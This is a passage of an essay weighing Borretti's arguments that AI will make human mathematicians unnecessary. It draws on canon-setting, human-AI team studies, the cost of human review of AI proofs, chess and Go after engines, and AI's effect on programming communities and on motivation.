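Borretti calls the fourth cope "nice". Timothy Gowers had supported the idea a week before the essay, in a 26 July blog post quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Gowers feared the destruction of mathematical culture, and he imagined the future mathematician choosing from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and writing a book about the selection. *Math after AI* (2026) points out that people remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi less for their discoveries than for organising what others already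 knew.

Borretti's reply, that AIs will be better architects, again depends on the premise that they will have superior skill, and again there is something to train on. The mathematicians who write mathlib list the main results at the top of each module's documentation, so the documentation records many small acts of canonisation. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) uses that record to test possible predictors of their choices, including how heavily later proofs rely on a theorem and how an AI judge rates it. It also tests whether a model trained on past selections can predict later ones. An AI that did this perfectly would have learned to organise mathematics as people do, but to organise it better, it would need some standard other than agreement with them.

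People have never agreed on that standard. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, reprints a 1964 letter by Carl Ludwig Siegel, one of the leading number theorists of the twentieth century. Siegel was disgusted by a textbook in which Serge Lang had recast some of his work in the newer, more abstract style. "I see a pig broken into a beautiful garden," Siegel wrote, and he feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century. The abstract style became standard. Both men's theorems were correct, so a proof checker could not have settled their disagreement.

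Canonising a result also requires somebody to find a good arrangement of the material and a community to adopt it, and the word "architect" covers both jobs. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, take up the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of a mathematical practice, which consists of a language, a stock of accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions that its members think important, and shared standards. An AI could propose changes to every one of these, but somebody has to accept the statements and find the questions important. AIs will settle the canon if they are the only readers left. As long as people are still reading, they can take up or ignore the proposals of even an AI with excellent judgement, as they can an excellent textbook. They would probably take them up most of the time, which would leave humans a small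 part in settling the canon.

### Whether being better is enough

Even if AI becomes better than people at all three jobs, people may still have something to add. As a toy example, suppose an AI estimates the value of a problem with a typical error of 1 unit, and a mathematician does so with a typical error of 3. If their errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives the mathematician's opinion a weight of 10%, which reduces the typical error from 1 to about 0.95. If the mathematician overrules the AI, the typical error is 3. So Borretti's argument holds for mathematicians who insist on choosing the direction, but not for those who only advise.

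This won't comfort many mathematicians, because the benefit is small and shrinks as the AI improves. With these numbers, the benefit disappears once the correlation between the mathematician's errors and the AI's reaches one third, where the best weight for the mathematician falls to zero. A model that learned its taste from mathematicians' writing may well share their blind spots.

A stronger objection concerns the word "better". *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) argues that mathematicians should help to choose the questions because computing power, energy and the time to check an argument are all finite. Somebody has to decide how to use them, and other people have to be able to contest the decision. Even in Borretti's version, a person is still "paying for the tokens", and an AI that picks more interesting problems by its own standards may not pick the ones that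 person wants solved. But people can have a say over aims as customers. A hospital, for example, can ask for a better scheduling algorithm without employing a mathematician.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, try to explain in *Mathematics of the Future* why mathematicians should still be employed, at least by universities. Their paper, from October, covers much of the same ground as the essay but doesn't respond to it. They name four functions of mathematics: discovering truths, forming part of human culture, supplying tools, and developing people's minds. They expect mathematicians to be needed "to formulate and prioritize questions" even after AI has become far stronger at research, though they admit that AI may eventually become better at that too. Their case doesn't depend on mathematicians remaining better at it, because they think the purpose of mathematics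 is to extend what people know and understand, beyond simply producing theorems. A theorem that nobody has understood doesn't serve that purpose, even if the AI that chose it has good taste.

They argue similarly about teaching. They expect demand for human teachers to continue because people are social, noting that students still attend lectures even though excellent free lectures and textbooks have been online for years. This is a fair point against the idea that the better teacher always wins. They also argue that universities change slowly and that donors have endowed posts that can't easily go to anything else. These reasons for delay might protect a mathematician who is 50 today, but they don't show that the subject will need mathematicians in 2070.

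Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to be stewards of a shared culture, judging, explaining and passing it on, and to care less about who owns which theorem. Others separate this role from any claim to superior human skill. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) states that its case does not require judgement or curation to remain uniquely human. It also warns that rewarding taste, which is much harder to measure than a count of theorems, could leave senior mathematicians to declare who has it. Hadari and Koberda likewise accept that mathematical production may no longer depend on people, but they would keep human traditions going so that later generations can take part in them.

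This is the most resilient answer to the three replies, since no improvement in AI can refute it. But it changes Borretti's question, which is whether mathematics will need people. The defenders of stewardship are prepared to concede that it won't. Whether society will pay for a tradition it doesn't need is a separate question, and the premise about better AI doesn't settle it.

Avigad, a logician who has worked with proof assistants for many years, is more cheerful and concedes much less. He thinks mathematicians are no more in competition with AI than drivers are with their cars. He also thinks language models that prove theorems have crowded out more inventive uses of computers, such as finding patterns in mathematical data, searching for unusual objects and building formal libraries. Companies have spent orders of magnitude more on the theorem provers than on these other uses. In his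 view, mathematicians should develop the neglected tools themselves, because computer scientists and technology companies lack the expertise and don't value mathematics in the same way.

The car is a poor comparison here because a car doesn't pick the destination, and Borretti predicts that AI will. The neglected tools won't protect mathematicians much either if AI keeps improving, since a system that can prove research theorems and write most of a laboratory's code can probably also tune a neural network or design a search. Avigad is more persuasive about the danger. He expects mathematics to lose much of its standing if scientists and engineers stop relying on it to understand what they are doing and turn to AI instead. Borretti predicts that they will, but Avigad thinks mathematicians can still prevent it by offering more than the advice to ask ChatGPT.

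### Students of AI mathematics

Borretti's reply to the fifth cope requires AI to be better than people only at discovery. It depends on the distance to the frontier growing too long to cover in a lifetime of study, "no matter how narrow" the student's focus. That distance is easy to confuse with the amount that is known, which is much more obviously growing.

Mathematical knowledge can grow enormously without increasing the minimum study a learner needs to get from school mathematics to some point on the frontier. Somebody who wants to understand the new limit on error-correcting codes can ignore non-sofic groups, Ramsey numbers and the rest of the August announcement. New discoveries add to the study required only if the learner has to go through them, and better exposition reduces it. Calculus was a research subject in the 1660s, and teenagers now learn it without reading Newton. A learner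 can also use a theorem without studying its proof.

A simple model has both effects. Let *L* be the length of the shortest path in years of study. Each year discovery adds *d* years to it, and better exposition removes a fraction *r* of it:

$$L_{t+1}=L_t+d-rL_t .$$

The path stops changing when the two effects balance, which happens at *L* = *d*/*r*. These figures are invented, to show how the model behaves:

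| Years of study added each year | Share of the path removed each year | Length at which the path settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 5 | 8% | 62.5 years |
| 5 | 16% | about 31 years |
| 5 | 40% | 12.5 years |

In the first row a person can always reach the frontier, however much mathematics accumulates, but in the second row nobody can. If a path of 12.5 years began to grow as in the second row, it would pass 40 years in the tenth year. Faster discovery alone therefore doesn't determine whether people can reach the frontier, because that depends only on the ratio of *d* to *r*. In his replies to the two previous copes, Borretti argues that AIs will be better teachers and better architects than people. Both would raise *r*, so the more right he is about them, the weaker his argument is here.

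Borretti worries that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones started from the same worry in his 2009 paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. In American patent data, he found that inventors were getting their first patent later in life, by a little over half a year per decade. They were also specialising more and working in larger teams. In related work, Jones found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their prizewinning research rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

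So the burden is real, but it grew slowly while knowledge grew very fast, which suggests that exposition and specialisation absorbed most of the increase. Age at first patent is only a rough measure of how long the learning takes, since it also depends on careers and funding. Teams matter too, because Borretti allows for a learner who specialises as far as possible, but not for a group whose members each know a different part of the material. Such a group might follow a proof that none of its members could follow alone.

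AI may speed up teaching, but perhaps not enough to keep up with AI discovery. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, one session of study raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations without AI, and access to AI added another 0.28, so students learned roughly a quarter more in the same time. If that held for a whole education, which is a very large assumption, a path of 12.5 years would shrink to a little under ten. But that would be a one-time reduction, and taking 8% off every year would require teaching to keep improving every year. Borretti could fairly reply that AI discovery speeds up with every new data centre, while the student's brain limits the speed of teaching.

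The model also assumes that exposition can compress everything, which favours the learner. If a tenth of what discovery adds to the path each year were irreducibly hard, the path in the second row of the table would never settle, because that hard core would add half a year to it every year indefinitely. Borretti's conclusion requires such a core on every route to the frontier, including the easiest. Results like the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check by hand, show that some routes were still short in July 2026, though AI may use up the nearby discoveries first.

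Even if Borretti is right about this, he has shown less than he needs to, because a student doesn't have to reach the frontier. Most people who study mathematics today never get near it, and a person could spend a happy life studying what AI discovered thirty years ago. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) considers what happens once AI builds mainly on results that no person has digested, and one possible answer is that people digest them late. People have already begun to do this. According to *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao posted a "digestion" of a new counterexample on his blog, apparently to show how mathematicians can be useful when research is automated. But the same paper argues that close reading is no substitute for authorship, and that people who lose the chance to find solutions themselves also lose the means to deeper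 progress.

Ted Chiang described this life in "Catching crumbs from the table", a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to it. "Metahumans", people with enhanced minds, have left ordinary people behind in science and share their findings in a form that nobody else can take in directly. Some human researchers have given up. The rest interpret metahuman science by studying translations of papers, taking apart devices and trying to work out what goes on in metahuman laboratories. The editorial defends this work as worthwhile and ends by reminding readers that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

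## The essay's case that nobody will need to understand the results, and why it says chess is different

The human scientists in Chiang's story study metahuman discoveries because they want to. People who hold the sixth cope think somebody will have to study what AI discovers, because a result is useless until a person understands it. Borretti replies that machines will use the results too. Some AIs will do the mathematics, others will turn it into science, and others will turn the science into engineering. A person who stops this process to understand it only adds cost, so firms that employ such people will lose to firms that don't.

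Borretti expects this to produce a "demon-haunted world", full of marvellous devices that run on engineering and mathematics nobody understands. The phrase comes from the title of astronomer Carl Sagan's 1995 book defending scientific thinking. Sagan worried that people would fall back on superstition in a society that depends on science but where almost nobody understands any. His remedy was for scientists to teach everyone else how to tell a good argument from a bad one, but in Borretti's version the scientists don't understand the devices either.

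### When a firm would drop human understanding

Borretti allows no exceptions, but competition will remove human understanding only where it costs a firm more than it saves. Suppose a firm wants to use an AI's result and could first pay a reviewer to understand it. Let *p* be the chance that the result has a serious flaw that every automatic check has missed, including checks by other AIs. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer finds such a flaw, and *L* the loss if nobody does. The review costs *C*, which covers both wages and whatever the firm loses by waiting. Reviewers also reject good results now and then, at an average cost of *F*. The firm does better without the reviewer when

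$$C+F>p\,q\,L.$$

A parcel company's AI might find a new way to plan routes, with a Lean proof that no route is more than 1% longer than necessary. A mathematician would need three weeks and $15,000 to understand the proof, and each week of waiting would cost the company $10,000 in fuel. If there were a flaw, the vans would run late for a few days until the company went back to the old method.

Suppose an insulin pump maker's AI has written a program for choosing doses, with a proof that the dose always stays within safe limits. A flaw could kill patients, but a team would need six months and $600,000 to understand the program, and the delay would cost $5 million in sales.

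In both cases let *p* be 2%, *q* 50% and *F* zero. With made-up but not absurd losses, the sums look like this:

| | Parcel routes | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review, with delay | $45,000 | $5.6 million |
| Loss from a flaw that nobody finds | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| Expected loss that the review prevents | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Better choice | Drop the review | Keep it |

The pump maker's answer changes if automatic checks improve until *p* is below 0.56%, or if the mathematics becomes so hard that the team's chance of finding a flaw drops below 14%. Borretti expects both to happen. Better teaching by AI would have the opposite effect, by making the review cheaper.

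Competition can also drive out reviews that are worth their cost. A rival that skips them saves $5.6 million on every product and has about an 82% chance of releasing ten products in a row without a flaw, so for years it will probably look like the better-run company. Its owners also can't lose more than the company is worth. If the company is worth $300 million, the review saves the owners an expected loss of only $3 million, and patients bear the rest of the risk. Firms may therefore behave as Borretti predicts even where human understanding would pay for itself from everyone else's point of view.

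### Specification errors, liability and regulation

Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The same problem has occurred outside Lean. In 2017, security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had already proved that the "handshake" by which a device joins such a network was secure, and their proof was correct. It showed that an attacker couldn't learn the secret key, but it didn't cover how often a device installs the key. Vanhoef and Piessens found that they could trick devices into installing the same key twice, which reset a counter that the encryption relied on.

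The pump's proof could have a similar gap. It might assume that the glucose sensor sends a reading every five minutes, when real sensors lose their signal if the patient rolls over on them. A reviewer has to know about pumps and patients to spot this, but doesn't need to follow the proof. That review is much cheaper, and it covers the area where the remaining flaws are most likely to be. So firms will probably stop paying people to understand proofs long before they stop paying people to understand what the proofs claim. Borretti's claim that no human needs to understand "any of it" would be true only if AIs were also better than people at noticing what a customer forgot to mention.

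The law can also change a firm's calculation about whether to keep people involved. Liability makes a firm pay for harm that others would otherwise bear, though only up to what it owns or has insured, and regulators can require a person to approve each decision. Medicine shows both kinds of pressure. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, one of whom, Vinod Khosla, is an investor in OpenAI. They predicted that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and that doctors who stay to correct it would probably make it perform worse. They also acknowledged that rules on liability, licensing and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients. The American Medical Association still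 holds that AI should assist doctors, not replace them.

Rules like these can keep a person involved, but they can't easily make that person understand anything, since a doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends satisfies the regulator. Rules also bind only the firms they cover, so a country that insisted on human understanding would need other countries to do the same or else have to block their products.

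### People with AI against AI alone

A human reviewer's value depends on how often they catch an AI's mistakes and how often they change its correct answers to wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

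Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern, and two later trials with doctors show that better design can change it:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4, 2024 trial (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a customised GPT-4, 2026 trial (means) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |

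Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves, unlike people who are bad at it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. A mathematician checking work far beyond human level would be like the people reading hotel reviews.

Most of those experiments used simple classifiers and predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. (AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers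 checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. So the analysis is also a small example of the trend Borretti describes.)

Access to GPT-4 hardly helped doctors in the first trial, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. In the second, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases but had the doctor and the AI each analyse a case before the AI wrote a comparison of their answers. The 70 doctors then scored nearly as well as the AI alone, with no statistically significant difference. A second opinion is worth much less if it copies the first, and the AI's supposedly independent list was unexpectedly affected by who went first. It included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did.

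Two other papers are more encouraging about people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, point out that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions that told participants whether they had been right. When participants got this feedback and the AI's explanations, people and AI together were ahead by 0.3, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, they were behind by 0.31. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people answering questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People averaged 55.5% alone and GPT-4o averaged 71%, and people who could talk to GPT-4o beat both. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. But GPT-4o was released in 2024, and a reviewer of new mathematics would rarely get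 prompt feedback, because a gap in a specification may take years to show.

In chess, people working with computers eventually lost their advantage over computers alone. According to Medical Economics, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed even the best human-AI teams.

This research supports Borretti in cases where a person can overrule a stronger AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists ways such oversight fails, including people rejecting a correct recommendation because they don't understand it. That would become more common as AI mathematics moved further from what the reviewer had learned. The evidence is weaker on the kind of review the pump maker needs. These experiments measure average scores on questions with known answers, and the doctors in the 2026 trial spent about ten or eleven minutes on each case. A trial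 with 254 cases will almost certainly miss a flaw that shows up once in ten thousand. The studies also provide little evidence about reviewers who can raise an alarm but can't change the result, which is probably the role a sensible firm would give them.

### Understanding as the product

Many mathematicians would object to valuing understanding as a safety check, because they regard understanding as what mathematics produces. They usually cite Thurston's 1994 essay, which uses the four-colour theorem as an example. The theorem is that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with an enormous computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought they had few doubts about the proof but wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He compared them to people who print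 out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

Thurston's essay was also a defence of his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results without publishing full proofs, and had used him as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but complained that it had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record of proof. Lean has since made their standards much easier to meet, but even a fully reliable proof can leave Thurston's question unanswered.

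Thurston had once driven mathematicians out of a field unintentionally by proving results so quickly. Early in his career he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions were left, and he blamed the departures on papers that recorded his conclusions without the background a newcomer needed, and on the shortage of credit for anyone else. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining how he thought. This drew people in, and the mailing list for his notes grew to about 1,200 people.

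David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, describes the system of credit behind this in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He calls the formal system of axioms and theorems "official math", and the intuition by which people find and understand it "secret math". The profession rewards the official kind. His example is one of his own unpublished papers. Its best theorem was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions, but finding those was hard. He later used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that result made his reputation. By his account, definitions earn a mathematician "zero points". If AI makes theorems easy to produce, it wrecks a system that rewards people for producing them, even if the understanding that the theorems were supposed to stand for is unchanged.

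Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, is less sure that understanding would be unaffected. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, he argues that mathematical concepts take the form they do because they suit human minds. He compares his own approach to an Olympiad problem with that of AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers *a* and *b* the greatest common divisor of *a*^*n* + *b* and *b*^*n* + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by a prime, because arithmetic with those remainders works much like school algebra. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by *ab* + 1, which usually isn't prime.

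With that choice, the proof is short. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *ab* + 1, so there are exponents *n*, as large as one likes, for which *a*^*n* and *b*^*n* both leave remainder 1. Since *ab* leaves the same remainder as −1, going down by one exponent gives

$$a^{n-1}\equiv a^{-1}\equiv -b,\qquad b^{n-1}\equiv b^{-1}\equiv -a \pmod{ab+1}.$$

So *ab* + 1 divides both numbers at exponent *n* − 1. The greatest common divisor has stopped changing, so *ab* + 1 must also divide both at exponent *n*. But at exponent *n*, *a*^*n* + *b* leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b* when divided by *ab* + 1. So *ab* + 1 divides *b* + 1, which is possible only if *a* = 1. The same argument gives *b* = 1.

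Each step is easy to check, but the proof doesn't show why anyone would start with *ab* + 1, and Venkatesh writes, "Who knows why?" Henry Yuen had the same trouble with Astra's proof in August. In this case a number theorist can translate between the two approaches without much effort. But Venkatesh thinks machines could rewrite mathematical concepts so completely that mathematicians of today and of the near future might hardly understand each other. People develop concepts partly to save themselves work, and they'll stop developing them where a machine does the work. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and he says he wouldn't have done so if a machine could have given him the answer.

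All three writers make a good case that something valuable would be lost, but they don't show that anyone will pay to keep it, and Borretti's reply is about who pays and who uses the results. Until now, anyone paying for useful mathematics has also had to pay for human understanding, because a person had to find the theorem and usually another person had to apply it. If AI can deliver the theorem alone, people who want the understanding will have to pay for it separately. Thurston did give a practical reason to want it when he argued that a breakthrough usually brings a new way of thinking that works on other problems. But that benefit goes to whoever does the next piece of work, which in Borretti's chain is another AI.

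Redefining mathematics doesn't solve the problem either. Thurston wrote in a 2010 post, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians". By that definition, Borretti's future contains no mathematics, but the devices still work just as well.

Venkatesh comes closest to arguing on Borretti's terms. He accepts that mathematics serves the wider culture as a tool for thinking, and "will only survive to the extent that it remains useful as such". People will still need to weigh arguments and agree on measurements, and an AI can't do that for them by proving more theorems. This creates real demand, but mostly for mathematics far from the frontier. Venkatesh himself says that the link to these purposes weakens as the mathematics gets more advanced. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, an example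 of very advanced mathematics, would soon test how much people want to understand a result they can already rely on.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

The seventh cope, which Borretti finds more interesting than the others, is that people could keep doing mathematics just as they still play chess, even though computers play it far better. He answers that chess is self-contained. Chess doesn't help anyone design a drug, and hardly anyone wants to watch two computers play, so human players have no market to lose. But mathematics is the "great dynamo of science", and a machine that does it better and more cheaply is worth a lot of money.

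He links the dynamo to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, a 1960 essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner. Wigner was struck that concepts mathematicians had developed largely for their beauty repeatedly turned out to describe nature, and far more precisely than the observations the theories were based on. Newton could check his law of gravitation only to within about 4%, but it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million.

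The cope's facts about chess are correct. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and has more than 277 million now, according to Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, and its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026. Many of those accounts must be dormant, but people played 23,035,551 games against each other on the site on one day in February, according to *State of Chess* (2026). Averre credits the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. None of these causes has much to do with chess engines, but the boom does show that people will still play chess when the best player in the world is a machine.

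Professional chess has survived, though it hasn't grown in proportion. Magnus Carlsen won $250,000 for first place at the 2025 Esports World Cup, as *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) mentions. But the prize fund for the world championship match fell from $3 million in 1990 to $2.5 million in 2024, a drop of about two thirds after inflation. Computers may not be to blame, since the title also lost much of its political interest when the Cold War ended. Still, a game can have millions of enthusiastic amateurs while very few people make a living from it.

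In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one. It beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 the next year. Professional tournaments continued. Lee retired in 2019 and said that, even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals since 1950, and found that the quality of their decisions rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared, partly because they began to try new moves. Go has had no boom like the one in chess, and the number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo.

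### Whether usefulness explains the difference

Mental arithmetic is a better test of Borretti's answer than chess, because it used to be useful. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Machines took over all of that work, as he would predict. Some people still calculate in their heads for fun, and there has been a Mental Calculation World Cup since 2004, but it attracts a few dozen competitors, while chess has millions of players. Neither skill has any practical use today, so usefulness can't explain why chess is more popular. Usefulness explains why the human computers lost their jobs, but whether people carry on afterwards depends on how much they enjoy the activity and whether others want to join in or watch.

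When it comes to jobs, much of pure mathematics looks more like chess than Borretti allows. No firm pays for research on non-sofic groups, so no rival can undercut it by replacing mathematicians with AI. Universities and governments pay for this research, and they don't go out of business when another university produces theorems more cheaply. But they pay partly in the hope that the research will be useful one day, and Wigner argued that nobody can tell in advance which parts will be. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that he had never done anything useful, yet number theory now protects much of the world's internet traffic. If AI can produce possibly useful theorems for less money, this reason for paying mathematicians disappears. The remaining reasons are their teaching and whatever value the public places on having people who understand the subject. Those might support a profession,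 though perhaps a smaller one.

Pure mathematics also differs from chess in a way that Borretti doesn't mention. Only one party can be first to prove a theorem, so a mathematician who has spent three years on a conjecture can suddenly lose the chance to settle it, whereas two people playing chess lose nothing when engines play a better game. Usefulness matters indirectly here, because mathematics as a whole is valuable enough that companies will spend money on machines that prove theorems, and those machines will solve problems that people were working on for pleasure. Mathematicians now compete with machines to be first. They could protect themselves by caring less about being first, as Thurston wanted, or by setting contests that exclude machines, as the Mathematical Olympiad already does for school pupils.

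## The essay's case that few people will keep doing mathematics on their own

People who hold the eighth cope accept nearly everything else in the essay. They grant that AI may take over mathematics as a profession, but expect people who love the subject to keep doing it in their own time. Borretti answers that "mathematics is embedded in a social context", and that very few people can keep up any activity for long purely because they enjoy it. People also want to be useful, to have some standing with others, and to see their work make a difference.

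Even if this is true, amateur mathematics might survive, because people can enjoy doing something together even when it is useless. Amateur choirs still rehearse every week though anyone can hear superb singing for free, and chess clubs continued after Deep Blue. So Borretti also has to show that AI will damage the social life of mathematicians, and he bases that argument on what has happened to programmers.

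### Programming as the precedent

When Borretti saw that AI would take over software, he too consoled himself with a plan to manage AI agents at work and write code for pleasure in his spare time. He still writes code for pleasure, but he finds that the conversation among programmers has become worse and more anti-intellectual. People who used to talk about compilers now talk about "loops" and "harnesses", the code that keeps an AI agent running. Anyone who puts a handmade project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, gets "slop PRs", careless AI-written changes that the owner has to read and reject. He also wonders whether anyone would care if he designed another programming language.

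AI-generated submissions do burden maintainers, the people who look after software projects. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for moving data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he reported that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI slop, and that only about one in twenty had identified a real flaw. Curl stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026. That month the drawing-software company tldraw announced that it would automatically close code changes proposed by outsiders, and in February GitHub gave projects a way to turn off such proposals. These examples are evidence of an added workload, but they don't show that maintainers enjoy programming less. Stenberg was glad to fix dozens of real bugs that a researcher found in curl with AI tools.

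Question-and-answer sites have suffered more. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, the largest such site for programmers, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time. By December 2025 programmers were posting fewer than 4,000 questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the site's peak. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead haven't lost interest in programming, but the people who enjoyed answering their questions have lost most of their audience, which is much closer to Borretti's complaint.

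Two studies looked at how open-source developers spend their time with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, though neither measured whether they enjoyed the work. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues found that leading maintainers with free access did about 12% more coding and about a quarter less project management. Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) found that core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived and that their own output fell by 19%. Both findings can be right, since Copilot helps the person who has it and makes work for whoever receives the code.

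The best evidence for Borretti's worry that nobody will care comes from Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing web pages. In January 2026 its creator, Adam Wathan, said it was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. AI agents were using the toolkit without any person visiting the site. Wathan laid off three of the company's four engineers. People do still design new programming languages. Steve Klabnik, who co-wrote the standard book on Rust, began one called Rue, but he had Claude write most of the code, so this may not be the kind of pleasure Borretti means.

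So the company programmers keep has changed much as Borretti describes, at least in open source, but none of these figures measures whether they are giving up programming for pleasure.

### What motivation research adds

Psychologists have tested parts of Borretti's claim about motivation, mostly on tasks that last a few minutes. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999. People who expected a reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue it in their free time than people who did it for nothing, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations depending on how they earned the reward. Praise made people more likely to continue, by 0.33 standard deviations. This is awkward for Borretti, because it means outside rewards don't simply add to the pleasure. If the race for theorems and jobs has been spoiling mathematics for some people, they may like it more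 when the race is over. But they would have the encouragement of praise only if someone was still there to give it.

Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec (2008) came close to testing how much work people do when nobody cares about it. Students searched sheets of random letters for repeated pairs, for a payment that shrank with each sheet, and could stop whenever they liked. They completed nine sheets on average when the experimenter looked over each one. They completed 6.8 when the experimenter put each sheet straight on a pile, hardly more than the 6.3 they completed when each sheet was shredded. Ariely's involvement calls for some caution, since a journal retracted a different paper of his in 2021 over fabricated data. The result also may not apply to mathematicians, because the task was dull and mathematicians at least start out liking what they do.

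AI may also directly reduce the pleasure of doing mathematics. In four online experiments with 3,562 people, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) found that those who did one task with a chatbot's help became less interested and more bored when they then did a different task alone. Nobody knows whether this effect lasts more than a few hours.

Deci and Ryan's broader theory is that people enjoy an activity for its own sake when it makes them feel free, competent and connected to others. If that's right, hardly anybody can rely on intrinsic motivation alone, and Borretti is right to be suspicious of the idea. But a club of amateurs can provide all three feelings if its members compare themselves with one another and not with Astra.

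### Why mathematicians do mathematics

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, makes the case for pleasure as the main motive in *Knowledge Collapse*, published in Boston Review in June 2026. He recalls that Stefaan Vaes, receiving a prize from the Queen of Belgium, told her that mathematicians choose their profession because they like it. Pierre Deligne, on winning the Abel Prize, said he had gone into research after learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". Harris calls mathematics one of the last examples of unalienated labour, meaning work whose product doesn't belong to somebody else. For contrast, he quotes an email from Handshake AI offering professors $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model.

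Harris thinks of this pleasure as shared. He describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which a proof or definition counts only if everyone is free to share it. He and Borretti therefore agree that mathematics is social, but disagree about whether mathematicians can still choose to keep it that way.

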